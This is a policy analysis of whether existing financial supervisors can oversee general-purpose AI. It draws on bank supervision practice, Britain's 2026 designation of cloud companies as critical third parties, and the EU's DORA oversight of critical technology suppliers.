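# Whether sector supervisors can oversee general-purpose AI used across their industries

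## Sector supervisors, general-purpose AI and the choice between them and an AI authority

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, can do many different tasks, such as drafting a letter, summarising a medical file and writing software. A small number of companies, called developers, train these models and sell access to them or release them for others to run. Deployers, such as banks, hospitals, insurers and public services, build the models into their own work.

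Most deployers already answer to a sector supervisor, a public body, such as a banking or medicines regulator, that licenses, examines and can punish firms in one industry. A general-purpose model is hard for a sector supervisor to oversee because the supervisor does not license the company that owns it, and firms in many other industries also rely on it. Some people conclude that governments need a dedicated AI authority, a public body whose main task is to oversee AI or its developers, whatever industry uses it. Others think the existing supervisors can manage, perhaps with more staff and wider powers.

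Finance has the most useful record on this question. Banks came to depend on a few cloud computing companies before they began renting AI models, and their supervisors had to respond. AI is also already widespread in finance, with adoption at 86% in a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*).

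### What a supervisor does

A supervisor watches the same firms year after year and can step in before anyone has lost money. Legislatures, by contrast, write general rules, and courts decide individual disputes that others bring to them. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision consists of powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors, for example, may read internal documents, interview staff at any level, examine a new product before it goes on sale and require changes if they object to what they find.

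Supervisors of large banks receive information almost continuously. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, which take up most of the supervisory staff's time, along with regular meetings and occasional deep examinations of a single topic. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Small banks have much less contact with their examiners. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced that more of them would qualify for an examination only every 18 months.

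Even at the big banks, examiners mostly check whether the bank's own process for managing risk is sound. They look at the underlying data when a question is especially important or an answer looks wrong. Under what is called model risk management, banks have rules for testing, documenting and monitoring the quantitative models they rely on, and an examiner typically asks whether the bank followed them. The FCA's AI Live Testing programme, in which firms work with the regulator while they put an AI system into service, takes the same approach. The OECD-hosted article *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* explains that the FCA reviews the firm's evidence and does not test the system itself.

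When an examiner finds a weakness, the first response is usually private. American examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a criticism that goes to the bank's board and obliges the bank to correct the fault. The statute set out in the Federal Register (2026) also allows harsher steps. An agency can order a bank to cease and desist from an unsafe practice, and can issue a temporary order if the danger is pressing. It can also fine the bank. The statute's own figures are up to $25,000 a day for certain reckless practices and more for knowing ones that cause substantial loss. The agency can even take away the bank's deposit insurance, which few banks could survive.

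Outsiders rarely see the early steps because examination reports and supervisory letters are confidential. So the scarcity of public criticism by supervisors of banks over AI is only weak evidence that they have not criticised banks in private. Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026) reported that two US agencies proposed in 2026 to let banks disclose confidential supervisory material without prior permission in some circumstances.

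American bank regulators narrowed their own discretion in 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a joint rule that took effect on 2 November. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), their examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention on only two grounds. One is an actual violation of banking law. The other is an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For anything milder, examiners can offer a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides what to do about it. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according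 to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Technology problems can still meet the higher bar. The agencies give the example of a bank that runs unsupported operating systems with poor patching, which attackers commonly exploit. A bank that cannot explain how its rented AI model works, but has broken no law and faces no foreseeable loss, would probably get only an observation.

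### From the developer to the loan applicant

Suppose a mid-sized bank wants an assistant that answers loan applicants' questions, collects their documents and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer. This is close to current practice. *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, by Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, reports that some advanced chatbots can already carry out loan applications and that banks have used machine learning in credit decisions for years.

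A developer trained the model the bank uses, on data unrelated to the bank. The model runs on the servers of a cloud company, which may be the developer's parent. A software vendor that specialises in lending rents access to the model, writes the standing instructions for its responses, connects it to credit files and sells the package as a subscription. The bank buys the subscription, links it to customer records and decides how far its loan officers may rely on the drafts. According to A-Team Insight's summary, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, counts five layers in the generative AI supply chain: hardware, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and user applications.

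If the assistant starts quoting wrong terms to self-employed applicants, the cause could be the bank's records, the vendor's instructions, or a new version of the model that the developer switched on last week.

The banking supervisor can read everything at the bank, including the contract, the pre-launch tests, the complaints and the loan files. The loan files alone may be enough to establish that self-employed applicants got wrong terms, without anyone examining the model itself. The supervisor can then press the bank to switch the assistant off and put things right for the customers. People who want a new AI authority sometimes overlook how much power the supervisor already has.

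The supervisor's position is weaker with the vendor and the cloud company, and it varies by country. The supervisor can normally see whatever the bank's contract entitles the bank to see. Some jurisdictions also give supervisors direct powers over suppliers, in some cases by designating a supplier as a critical third party, meaning one so important to the financial system that supervisors oversee it directly. The supervisor usually has no access to the developer, because the bank may have no contract with the developer (the vendor holds it) and the developer is outside the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between the firms a supervisor may oversee and those it may not.

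Supervisors mostly deal with this gap by treating the model as third-party risk, the risk of depending on an outside supplier, and holding the bank responsible for managing it. Crisanto and colleagues call this the prevalent approach, but note that the concentration of cloud and AI services in a few large technology firms strengthens the case for direct oversight. The FSB's draft "sound practices" of June 2026, summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), also include supply-chain concentration and continuity among the things a financial institution should manage itself.

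The weak point is that banks know little about the AI they use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reported findings on suppliers from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the survey behind the 86% figure. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. A supervisor that asks a bank about its model will therefore often hear what the supplier told the bank. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire and they were reporting on themselves, so the exact percentages call for some caution, though firms have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance.

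### Three ways to divide the work

Governments could leave AI to the existing sector supervisors. The main argument for this is that harm happens where somebody uses a model, and that financial rules already apply whatever technology a firm chooses. A banking supervisor also knows what a bad loan looks like, which an AI specialist may not. Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), writing from Italy's central bank, accept in *From principles to practice* that no single authority can master AI alone, but they propose that the existing authorities share expertise and information.

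Governments could instead create a dedicated AI authority. Sector supervisors encounter a model only once a firm they oversee uses it, but some of the most serious dangers may arise earlier, when a developer uses an unreleased model internally and no bank or hospital is involved. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six leading developers in the United States, few enough for one specialist body to watch each of them closely. Some developers have backed the idea. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

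The remaining option is to have one body oversee models and the sector supervisors oversee uses. Each would work on the part of the chain it can see and understand, and the developer would not have to explain the same model to a dozen regulators. Britain is still debating whether to create a new regulator, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* leans towards this kind of split. It suggests clarifying what existing regulators must do, and perhaps adding a new one later for safety issues that cut across sectors. The danger is that neither body deals with a fault because each thinks it belongs to the other. In the loan example, the banking supervisor could treat the wrong terms as a model problem while the model body treated them as a lending problem.

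Splitting oversight between sector supervisors and an AI authority also leaves open what "overseeing models" means. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) objects to the usual choice between regulating models and regulating uses, and proposes regulating large developers as companies. Under that approach, the AI authority would look more like a bank supervisor than a product-testing laboratory.

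### Six tests for an overseer

Whichever body does the work, the same six tests show whether it can.

| Test | Question | Evidence of a pass | Evidence of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Can the body demand records from the company where the fault lies? | A law that covers the supplier or developer, and a case of the body using it | The body can only ask the bank to ask its supplier |
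| Expertise | Can its staff challenge what a firm tells them about a model? | Staff find faults that the firm missed | Reviews stop at the firm's paperwork |
| Information | Does it learn of incidents, test results and new versions? | Firms or developers must report them, and do | It depends on voluntary surveys, news stories and suppliers' assurances |
| System-wide view | Does it know how many firms rely on one model, and what would happen if the model failed? | An up-to-date map of dependencies, or exercises across many firms | It knows each firm separately |
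| Power to act | Can it make somebody repair, restrict or withdraw a model? | An order or a penalty changed a company's conduct | It can only advise, or can only restrain the deployer |
| Speed | Does it act before the harm spreads or the model changes again? | Days or weeks from fault to remedy | An examination or a designation takes years |

A supervisor's track record is better evidence of whether it can oversee general-purpose AI than its mandate is, because a statute may grant a power that nobody has used. Where a law is too new to have a record, nobody knows yet whether supervision under it will work.

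Existing supervisors have visible gaps in several of these. On expertise, Borgogno and Perrazzelli write that private financial institutions have better specialists and more computing power than the authorities, and worry that firms will take bigger risks if they think nobody can follow what they are doing. On information, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on 28 responses to a survey of its members and concluded that their monitoring was "still at an early stage". Most of the authorities' data collections were voluntary for firms, and many were one-offs. Only a few authorities gathered data on whether AI was pushing firms towards the same market decisions at the same time, which is part of the system-wide view. Critics of the new American rule complained that it neglected risks to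 the system as a whole, and the two agencies replied that systemic risk was a separate concept, outside the scope of the rule. Other parts of government may cover systemic risk, but it is not the bank examiner's job.

The evidence on speed is thinner. *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that an inspector general found Federal Reserve staff took "several months" to update their findings after banks had resolved the issues. This gives some idea of how quickly the institution works, but it does not prove that examiners are slow to spot dangers. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) goes much further, arguing that AI makes private firms fast enough to overwhelm human supervisors, who will need their own AI systems connected directly to the firms' systems. An 18-month examination cycle does look long when a developer may replace its model several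 times in that period.

### Why cloud computing is the precedent, and where it misleads

Supervisors first met several of these difficulties when banks moved their computing to the cloud. The suppliers were few and mostly outside the regulatory perimeter. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the top three companies made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named for their AI. The comparable figure in 2026, which covers cloud and computing power together, was 79%. Examiners trained in credit and accounts also lacked the expertise to assess the technology.

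Another concern is concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers. It can lead to a common failure, where one fault hits many firms at once because they share a supplier or a model. This is harder for a financial system to absorb than the same number of faults spread over a year. Cyber attacks raise the same problem, since an attacker who finds a hole in widely used software can exploit it at many banks. Supervisors have responded to both with operational resilience, the ability to keep essential services running through a disruption or to restore them quickly.

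AI suppliers fit much of this description, and some are also cloud companies. The FSB points to global technology firms that offer both the models and the infrastructure to run them. Supervisors' record with cloud companies is therefore decent evidence of what they could do about AI developers, at least on legal reach and on seeing the system as a whole.

It is weaker evidence on expertise. A cloud service follows its customer's instructions. When it fails, even badly, it usually stops or slows, and engineers can generally trace the fault to a bad update or a failed part. A model's behaviour can change from one version to the next and can surprise the company that made it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous capabilities "can arise unexpectedly" in the most advanced models. The FCA has found a more everyday form of the problem in its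 live testing. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, can take so many different paths that no firm can test all the relevant ones before launch. Firms often respond by putting a human in charge, but that is a limited check on what an agent might do.

This undercuts operational resilience, the main idea that supervisors took from cloud and cyber risk, which is about whether a service is running. The loan assistant could run all year without interruption and still give self-employed applicants the wrong terms, and the error would not appear in any outage report. Supervisors also lack an agreed measure of frontier AI risk to hold developers to. Finance has value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose, and nuclear regulators have the expected frequency of damage to a reactor core.

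The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. Models looked less concentrated than cloud services in the 2024 survey, where the top three companies made up 44% of reported model providers, and models with freely downloadable weights give banks an alternative. A bank could plausibly change its model faster than it could move its data centre, but it would then have to test the loan assistant again because the new model will make different mistakes.

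## Britain's direct oversight of cloud companies that banks depend on

On 13 July 2026, three British regulators began to oversee four cloud companies directly: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Before that, the regulators relied largely on what banks could tell them about these suppliers. They can now demand information directly from the companies, set rules for them and act against any that break those rules. The British case gives some idea of how long it would take to introduce similar powers over AI developers and how much those powers would cover.

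### Eight years from monitoring to oversight

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the committee had been watching financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers since 2017, and on cloud companies in particular since 2018. In July 2021 it concluded that this dependence could make the system less stable without "greater direct regulatory oversight" of the suppliers' resilience.

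In 2019 the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, reported on IT failures in finance. The UK government (2022) cited that report when it announced that it would seek new powers, and Parliament granted them in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA then had to write the rules. The FCA dates the draft to December 2023 and the final version to November 2024. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a company only once the Treasury has designated it as a critical third party, and the Treasury designated no companies for another eighteen months.

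| Step | Dates | Time taken | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the risk | 2018 to July 2021 | About 3 years | FPC |
| Deciding to seek powers | July 2021 to June 2022 | 11 months | Treasury |
| Passing the law | June 2022 to June 2023 | 1 year | Government and Parliament |
| Writing the rules | June 2023 to November 2024 | Over 16 months | The three regulators |
| Choosing the first companies | November 2024 to July 2026 | 20 months | The regulators and the Treasury |

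A new law and a new rulebook were bound to take time, particularly for companies outside the regulatory perimeter. The delay at the last step is harder to defend, because the four companies were the largest cloud providers to British finance and cannot have been difficult to find. The Treasury had published its procedure in March 2024, so the regulators could have prepared their case while they finished the rules.

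The regulators and the Treasury each described the next step as the other's responsibility. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Tom Mutton of the Bank of England said on 15 October that choosing companies was "an HM Treasury decision" and that the authorities still had to work through how they would use the regime in practice. Three weeks later the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told the same MPs that the regulators had to make recommendations before the Treasury's process could start. Wiles reported in *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties* that a Treasury official expected the process to take about six months from then.

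HM Treasury's guidance also allows six months, usually giving a company three months to make its case and the Treasury three more to decide. If the Treasury kept to that timetable, it received the recommendations around the start of 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The regulators would then have taken about twelve of the eighteen months and the Treasury six. This is an inference from the published timetable, and it slightly understates the Treasury's responsibility for the delay, because the Treasury could have designated a company without waiting for a recommendation.

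### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, five days after Mutton gave evidence, a fault at Amazon's data centre hub in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps in many countries. In Britain, it affected Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the website of HMRC, the tax authority, according to Wiles. A failure in automation systems triggered the outage, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. The outage did not endanger the financial system, but it was the kind of failure the FPC had been watching for since 2018, in which one fault affects several institutions at once.

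Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, wrote to Rigby the same day to ask why the Treasury had not designated Amazon. The committee's *AI in financial services* (2025) lists a reply dated 29 October, another letter from Hillier on 4 November and a second reply on 13 November. Rigby also told the committee in person that the Treasury would designate companies within a year. The government had not previously given a date.

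Designation would have required Amazon to test beforehand how it would cope with a severe failure, and to keep regulators and affected firms informed. It would probably not have prevented the outage. HMRC would not have benefited directly, because the regime covers only services to the financial sector.

Banks have had outages like this before. A few days earlier, David Geale of the FCA had told the Treasury Committee that third parties caused around 38% of recent outages.

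### How the regime works

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how much the services matter to essential activities, how many financial firms use them, and what types of firms these are. It must also consult the regulators and the supplier. Parliament does not debate or vote on a designation.

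The Treasury designates a legal entity, not a service. It then tells the entity in writing which of its services count as material, and the regulators review that list from time to time. A cloud company's newer product could therefore come under oversight later without the Treasury designating the company again.

The rulebook begins with six broad duties, called Fundamental Rules. A designated company must act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and be prudent. It must also manage its risks effectively, keep its affairs under responsible control, and be open and cooperative with the regulators. These duties closely resemble the principles that the PRA applies to banks. More detailed requirements include rules on cyber security, the company's own suppliers, and changing a service or ending it in an orderly way.

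The company must give the regulators evidence that it meets the rules. It sends them an interim self-assessment within three months of designation and a full one every year. For each material service, it sets a limit on tolerable disruption and tests whether it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario, such as a cyber attack or the loss of a data centre. It must also rehearse its incident plan with some of the firms it serves.

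When something goes wrong, the company sends an initial report, then updates and a final report, to both the regulators and the affected firms. This helps banks, which often cannot tell during an outage whether the fault is their own.

Self-assessment is weak because the company judges its own work. The regulators can check it by asking for a section 166 report, or skilled-person review, in which an outside expert examines the company and reports back. Claims Journal (2024) compared these reviews to those that financial firms already undergo. They also let the regulators hire expertise they lack, which could matter a good deal if a designated company ever sold AI models.

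If a company breaks the rules, the regulators can direct it to do something or to stop, censure it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict or ban its services to financial firms. The Act gives them no power to fine it. A ban would be hard to use, because barring Microsoft from serving British banks would cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent. Public criticism may be a more useful threat, since a cloud company's business depends on its reputation for reliability.

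Nobody knows yet how the powers would work against a company that resisted. In the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, all four cloud companies welcomed the regime or promised to cooperate. The regulators have also not settled who pays for the oversight. In November 2026 they asked for views on how to recover their costs, with replies due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

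### The limits of designation

The regime covers only the systemic services that a company sells to the financial sector. A hospital may run on the same Amazon servers as a bank, but the financial regulators have no mandate to ask how the hospital would manage without those servers. The regulators may still help the hospital indirectly if Amazon fixes a weakness for all its customers.

Even within finance, oversight covers only the resilience of the service. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that designation is not the same as authorisation, the licence a bank needs. The regulators do not license Amazon and have not approved its products.

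Banks also remain fully responsible for managing their suppliers. They must still investigate a supplier before signing a contract, and plan for its failure. The Treasury told MPs in a letter, quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer, that designation implies no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of a company's services. The clarification is useful because a bank might otherwise treat designation as an endorsement and stop checking the supplier itself.

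Direct oversight still leaves banks answerable for things they cannot easily verify. The regulators received 62 responses to their draft rules, and Financial News reports that suppliers and financial firms often disagreed. Suppliers wanted to keep compliance costs down, while firms wanted more information and accountability from suppliers. The final rules give firms more information, particularly about incidents, but a bank that chose a fragile supplier is still at fault.

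### "Wait and see"

The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. It heard from financial firms, academics, the regulators and Rigby, and wrote to AI providers for their views. In its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm.

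The regulators' evidence in October had given the MPs some grounds for this. John Grady, a committee member, asked whether any of the regulators had told a firm that it lacked the right management structures for AI. Geale knew of no such case, although the FCA had taken action over older kinds of algorithm in high-cost lending. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, called the systemic risks "hypothetical future worlds". He said the FPC had made no recommendations because it did not think the AI already in use posed a systemic risk.

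The committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and wrote that it was "not clear to us" why the Treasury had been so slow. It wanted the FPC to use its formal power of recommendation, if necessary, to speed up the Treasury. It also called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. Finally, it recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must answer for.

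The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April 2026 (*AI in financial services*, 2026). The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026). The Treasury argued that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI. It was gathering evidence on designation and expected to make its first decisions in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

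The FCA answered that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already cover AI. It pointed to its work with firms testing AI products and to the Mills Review, an independent study it had commissioned on AI in retail finance.

The Bank gave the most detailed reply. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) listed several years of discussion papers, surveys, roundtables and guidance. She agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was working through scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and financial markets, and planned to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. The Bank and its foreign counterparts were also developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might all move in the same direction and worsen a crisis.

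However, Breeden gave no date for an AI stress test. A scenario exercise helps the Bank understand what might happen, while a stress test can show whether particular firms would cope. The Bank's list shows that it was working on AI, but most of the items are ways of learning about AI or advising firms on it, and few require anyone to change anything. The committee's criticism was strongest on designation, where the rules had been complete for over a year but the authorities had not applied them to anyone.

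The Treasury designated the four cloud companies in July, well before the committee's deadline. The committee also asked it to designate AI providers, which it has not done except to the extent that the cloud companies provide AI themselves.

### Whether an AI developer could be next

The Treasury announced five more designations on 17 November 2026, bringing the total to nine. The five firms are BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). They supply services such as investment software, market data and payments technology, and none is mainly an AI developer. In July, Hillier had said "there may come a time" for the government to consider designating specific AI firms, but she did not name one or ask for immediate action.

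Breeden confirmed that the law would allow the Treasury to designate a provider of AI services if a failure of those services would threaten financial stability. It is harder to say whether any developer meets that test today.

Many financial firms use models from the same few developers, so the number of customers is unlikely to be an obstacle. How firms use the models is a bigger obstacle. Mutton told the Treasury Committee that firms rated roughly 70% of their AI uses as low-impact. In April 2026 Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, though she warned that the risks could grow rapidly.

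If the developer behind the loan assistant went offline for a day, loan officers would write their own recommendations and applicants would wait longer, but the financial system would keep working. If the same model screened payments for fraud at most large banks, a day's outage could delay wages and house purchases across the country, and the Treasury would have a much stronger case for bringing the developer under direct oversight. According to HSF Kramer's summary, the Mills Review expects much of the critical infrastructure of finance to run on AI by 2030.

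The drawback is that a company meets the criteria only after banks have come to depend on it. The FPC watched banks move to the cloud for three years, and by the time oversight began, the banks could not easily have moved back. Designation could also come late for AI, unless the Treasury is willing to act on dependence it foresees.

Regulators may be able to oversee AI models more quickly through the cloud companies. Many banks rent their models from a cloud company rather than from the developer. Mutton told MPs that it was hard to separate an AI model from the cloud service it runs on, since they "tend to come as a package". Because the regulators can revise the list of material services, they could probably bring a cloud company's AI platform under oversight without a new designation. The public announcements name companies but not individual services, so outsiders cannot tell whether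 this has already happened.

That route would still not give the regulators direct oversight of the developer. Amazon would have to manage the risks from a developer whose model it hosts, and the regulators could question Amazon about how it did so. They would again be asking a customer about its supplier, one step further up the supply chain, although Amazon is in a much better position than a mid-sized bank to get answers.

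Designating the developer itself would give the regulators much more. The developer would have to protect its systems against attack, report serious incidents, plan for outages and give its customers a way to leave. The requirement on changes to a service could be particularly useful, since Mutton described knowing when a model has changed as one of the hardest parts of controlling it. A designated developer would at least need an orderly process for introducing new versions.

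The rules would do much less about what the model tells people, because misstating loan terms is neither an outage nor a security breach. A regulator might argue that a model that misleads borrowers at thirty banks has failed as a service, or that its developer did not use due skill and care. But officials have repeatedly described the regime as covering resilience, so the developer would have good grounds to object.

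Responsibility for the wrong terms would therefore stay with the banks and their ordinary supervisors. Geale told MPs that he would not expect FCA supervisors to examine an individual model, because "they are not coders", and that they could not spot a rogue piece of data. They would instead look at complaints and sales figures and expect the firm to find the cause. This could work quite well at one lender, but if thirty lenders each received a handful of complaints, it might take some time for anyone to notice that the lenders shared a model.

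Designation would also give the regulators no clear right to ask about models that a developer uses only internally, because the developer does not supply those models to the financial sector.

### The six tests

The British regime has the legal reach to oversee cloud companies, since the law covers them and the Treasury has used it nine times. It is not public whether the regulators have yet forced a company to hand over something it wanted to keep. The law also covers AI developers, but the Treasury has not used it for them.

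The Bank's expertise in technology is improving from a low base. Mutton said that people with backgrounds in credit and market risk dominated supervision when he joined, and that knowledge of technology had since become a growing part of the work. He thought it unrealistic to train every supervisor to interrogate an AI model, but wanted enough specialists to question a firm's main choices of model and data. The Bank also turns to other parts of government for technical knowledge. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) described the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise as essential and wrote that the Bank was fortunate to be able to draw on the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The country's most experienced financial supervisor already relies on an AI specialist outside its sector, which is evidence against the idea that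 sector supervisors could do the whole job alone.

The regulators should learn far more about cloud companies than before, through self-assessments and incident reports. They will also get more information from banks after 18 March 2027, when new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers begin. The regime does not require self-assessments or incident reports from a stand-alone AI developer. Bailey wrote that the Bank was talking directly to leading AI providers, but these talks are voluntary and a developer can end them at any time.

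The system-wide view is the best part of the British record. The FPC identified the concentration in cloud services years before the Amazon outage. It has a reason to look for concentration that individual banks lack because, as Hall told MPs, firms often choose what suits them privately over what would be best for the system. But the view has limits. Bailey warned about technology suppliers that fall below the threshold for designation but serve several sectors, and no financial regulator is responsible for what would happen if one of them failed across all those sectors at once.

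The regulators' power to act against cloud companies is unproven, because they have held it only since July 2026 and have announced no order or censure. They cannot fine a company, and they could hardly ban one that banks depend on. They can still act on a developer's AI model only through the banks that use it.

The regime does worst on speed. Five years passed between the FPC's conclusion and the first day of oversight. Much of that time went into building the regime, which the Treasury will not have to do again, and it named its second group of companies four months after the first. But a new designation should still take about six months after the regulators recommend it, and a developer may have replaced its model by then.

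## The European Union's oversight of critical technology suppliers to finance

The European Union named its first critical technology suppliers almost eight months before Britain did. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, banks, insurers and investment firms keep registers of their contracts for technology services. Supervisors use these registers to find the suppliers that finance depends on most, then examine those suppliers directly. They can make a supplier open its records but usually cannot order it to change anything.

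Three EU bodies run the oversight together. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers and pension funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers securities markets. Much of their other work is coordinating national supervisors, so examining Amazon or Microsoft is unusual for them.

### From contract registers to a list of suppliers

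The authorities chose the first suppliers between April and November 2025. EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they first collected the firms' registers. They then worked with national supervisors to assess how critical each supplier was, notified those that appeared critical, and considered their objections before making a final decision.

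Article 31 of the Act sets four criteria for designating a supplier as critical. The authorities must consider how much damage a large-scale failure of the supplier would do to financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether firms rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Indirect reliance counts too, for example when a bank's software vendor rents its servers from the supplier.

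For the last criterion, the Act considers the cost, time and risk of moving to another supplier as well as the number of alternatives. An AI developer could therefore qualify, although it might dispute that it meets this criterion because banks can sometimes switch models fairly easily.

A supplier has six weeks to object, and oversight must begin within a month of the authorities notifying it of its designation. A supplier that is not on the list can apply to join it, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

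The Act makes one of the three authorities the supplier's lead overseer, based on whose firms hold the most assets among the supplier's customers. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) records the EBA as lead overseer for all 19 suppliers on the first list. This is probably because banks have very large balance sheets. A joint examination team for each supplier assists the lead overseer. It includes staff from the three authorities and the national supervisors of the supplier's customers.

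Every year the lead overseer writes an oversight plan for each supplier. The supplier sees a draft and has 15 days to explain how the plan would affect its customers outside finance. Once the plan is final, national supervisors may take measures concerning the supplier only if the lead overseer agrees, which should spare it conflicting demands from different countries.

### Nineteen suppliers, but no stand-alone AI developer

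The list of 18 November 2025 includes large cloud companies, data centre operators, network companies and financial technology specialists, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The companies named in Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix and the consultancy Accenture. At least five of the companies on the list, including Oracle and Bloomberg, are also among Britain's nine.

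OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, as Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes. Google trains its own models but is listed as a cloud company. Under the Act, the authorities assess the technology services of a corporate group as a whole, so they have a good argument for examining the models that Google sells to banks. They have less basis for examining a developer that sells its models through another company's cloud. They could ask the cloud company what it knows about the developer, much as the British regulators could.

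At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for joint oversight in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs that oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in coming under it. Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, also reported that supervisors expected to oversee AI firms directly.

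Some developers may want this oversight. A developer that sells to hundreds of European banks has to answer questions from each of them, and may hope that a single overseer would shorten those conversations. If a developer applied now, the authorities would have to decide by about June 2027.

### What a supplier must do and what it can refuse

The lead overseer's powers to gather information are much stronger than its powers to change what a supplier does.

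| What the overseer does | Must the supplier comply? | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a simple request for information | No, but any answer must be accurate | The overseer can issue a formal demand |
| Formally demands information | Yes | A daily penalty |
| Investigates records and questions the supplier's representatives | Yes | A daily penalty |
| Inspects premises in the EU | Yes | A daily penalty, and national supervisors may make firms end their contracts |
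| Inspects premises outside the EU | No | The overseer relies on the information it has |
| Recommends a change | No, but the supplier must accept or explain within 60 days | The overseer names the supplier publicly if it does not reply or its explanation is inadequate |
| Requests a report on what the supplier did about a recommendation | Yes | A daily penalty |

Article 35 allows the penalty only when a supplier fails to comply with requirements on information, investigations, inspections or follow-up reports. The overseer must first give the supplier at least 30 days to comply. It can then charge up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, each day for at most six months.

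A supplier with a yearly turnover of €100 billion takes in about €274 million a day, so the penalty could reach €2.74 million a day. Over six months that comes to about €500 million, or 0.5% of a year's turnover. Few companies would pay that much to avoid handing over routine documents, but one with something very damaging to hide might. The daily penalty also stops after six months, even if the company still refuses.

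A supplier faces no penalty for ignoring a recommendation. If it truthfully reported that it had done nothing, it would apparently have met its duty to report.

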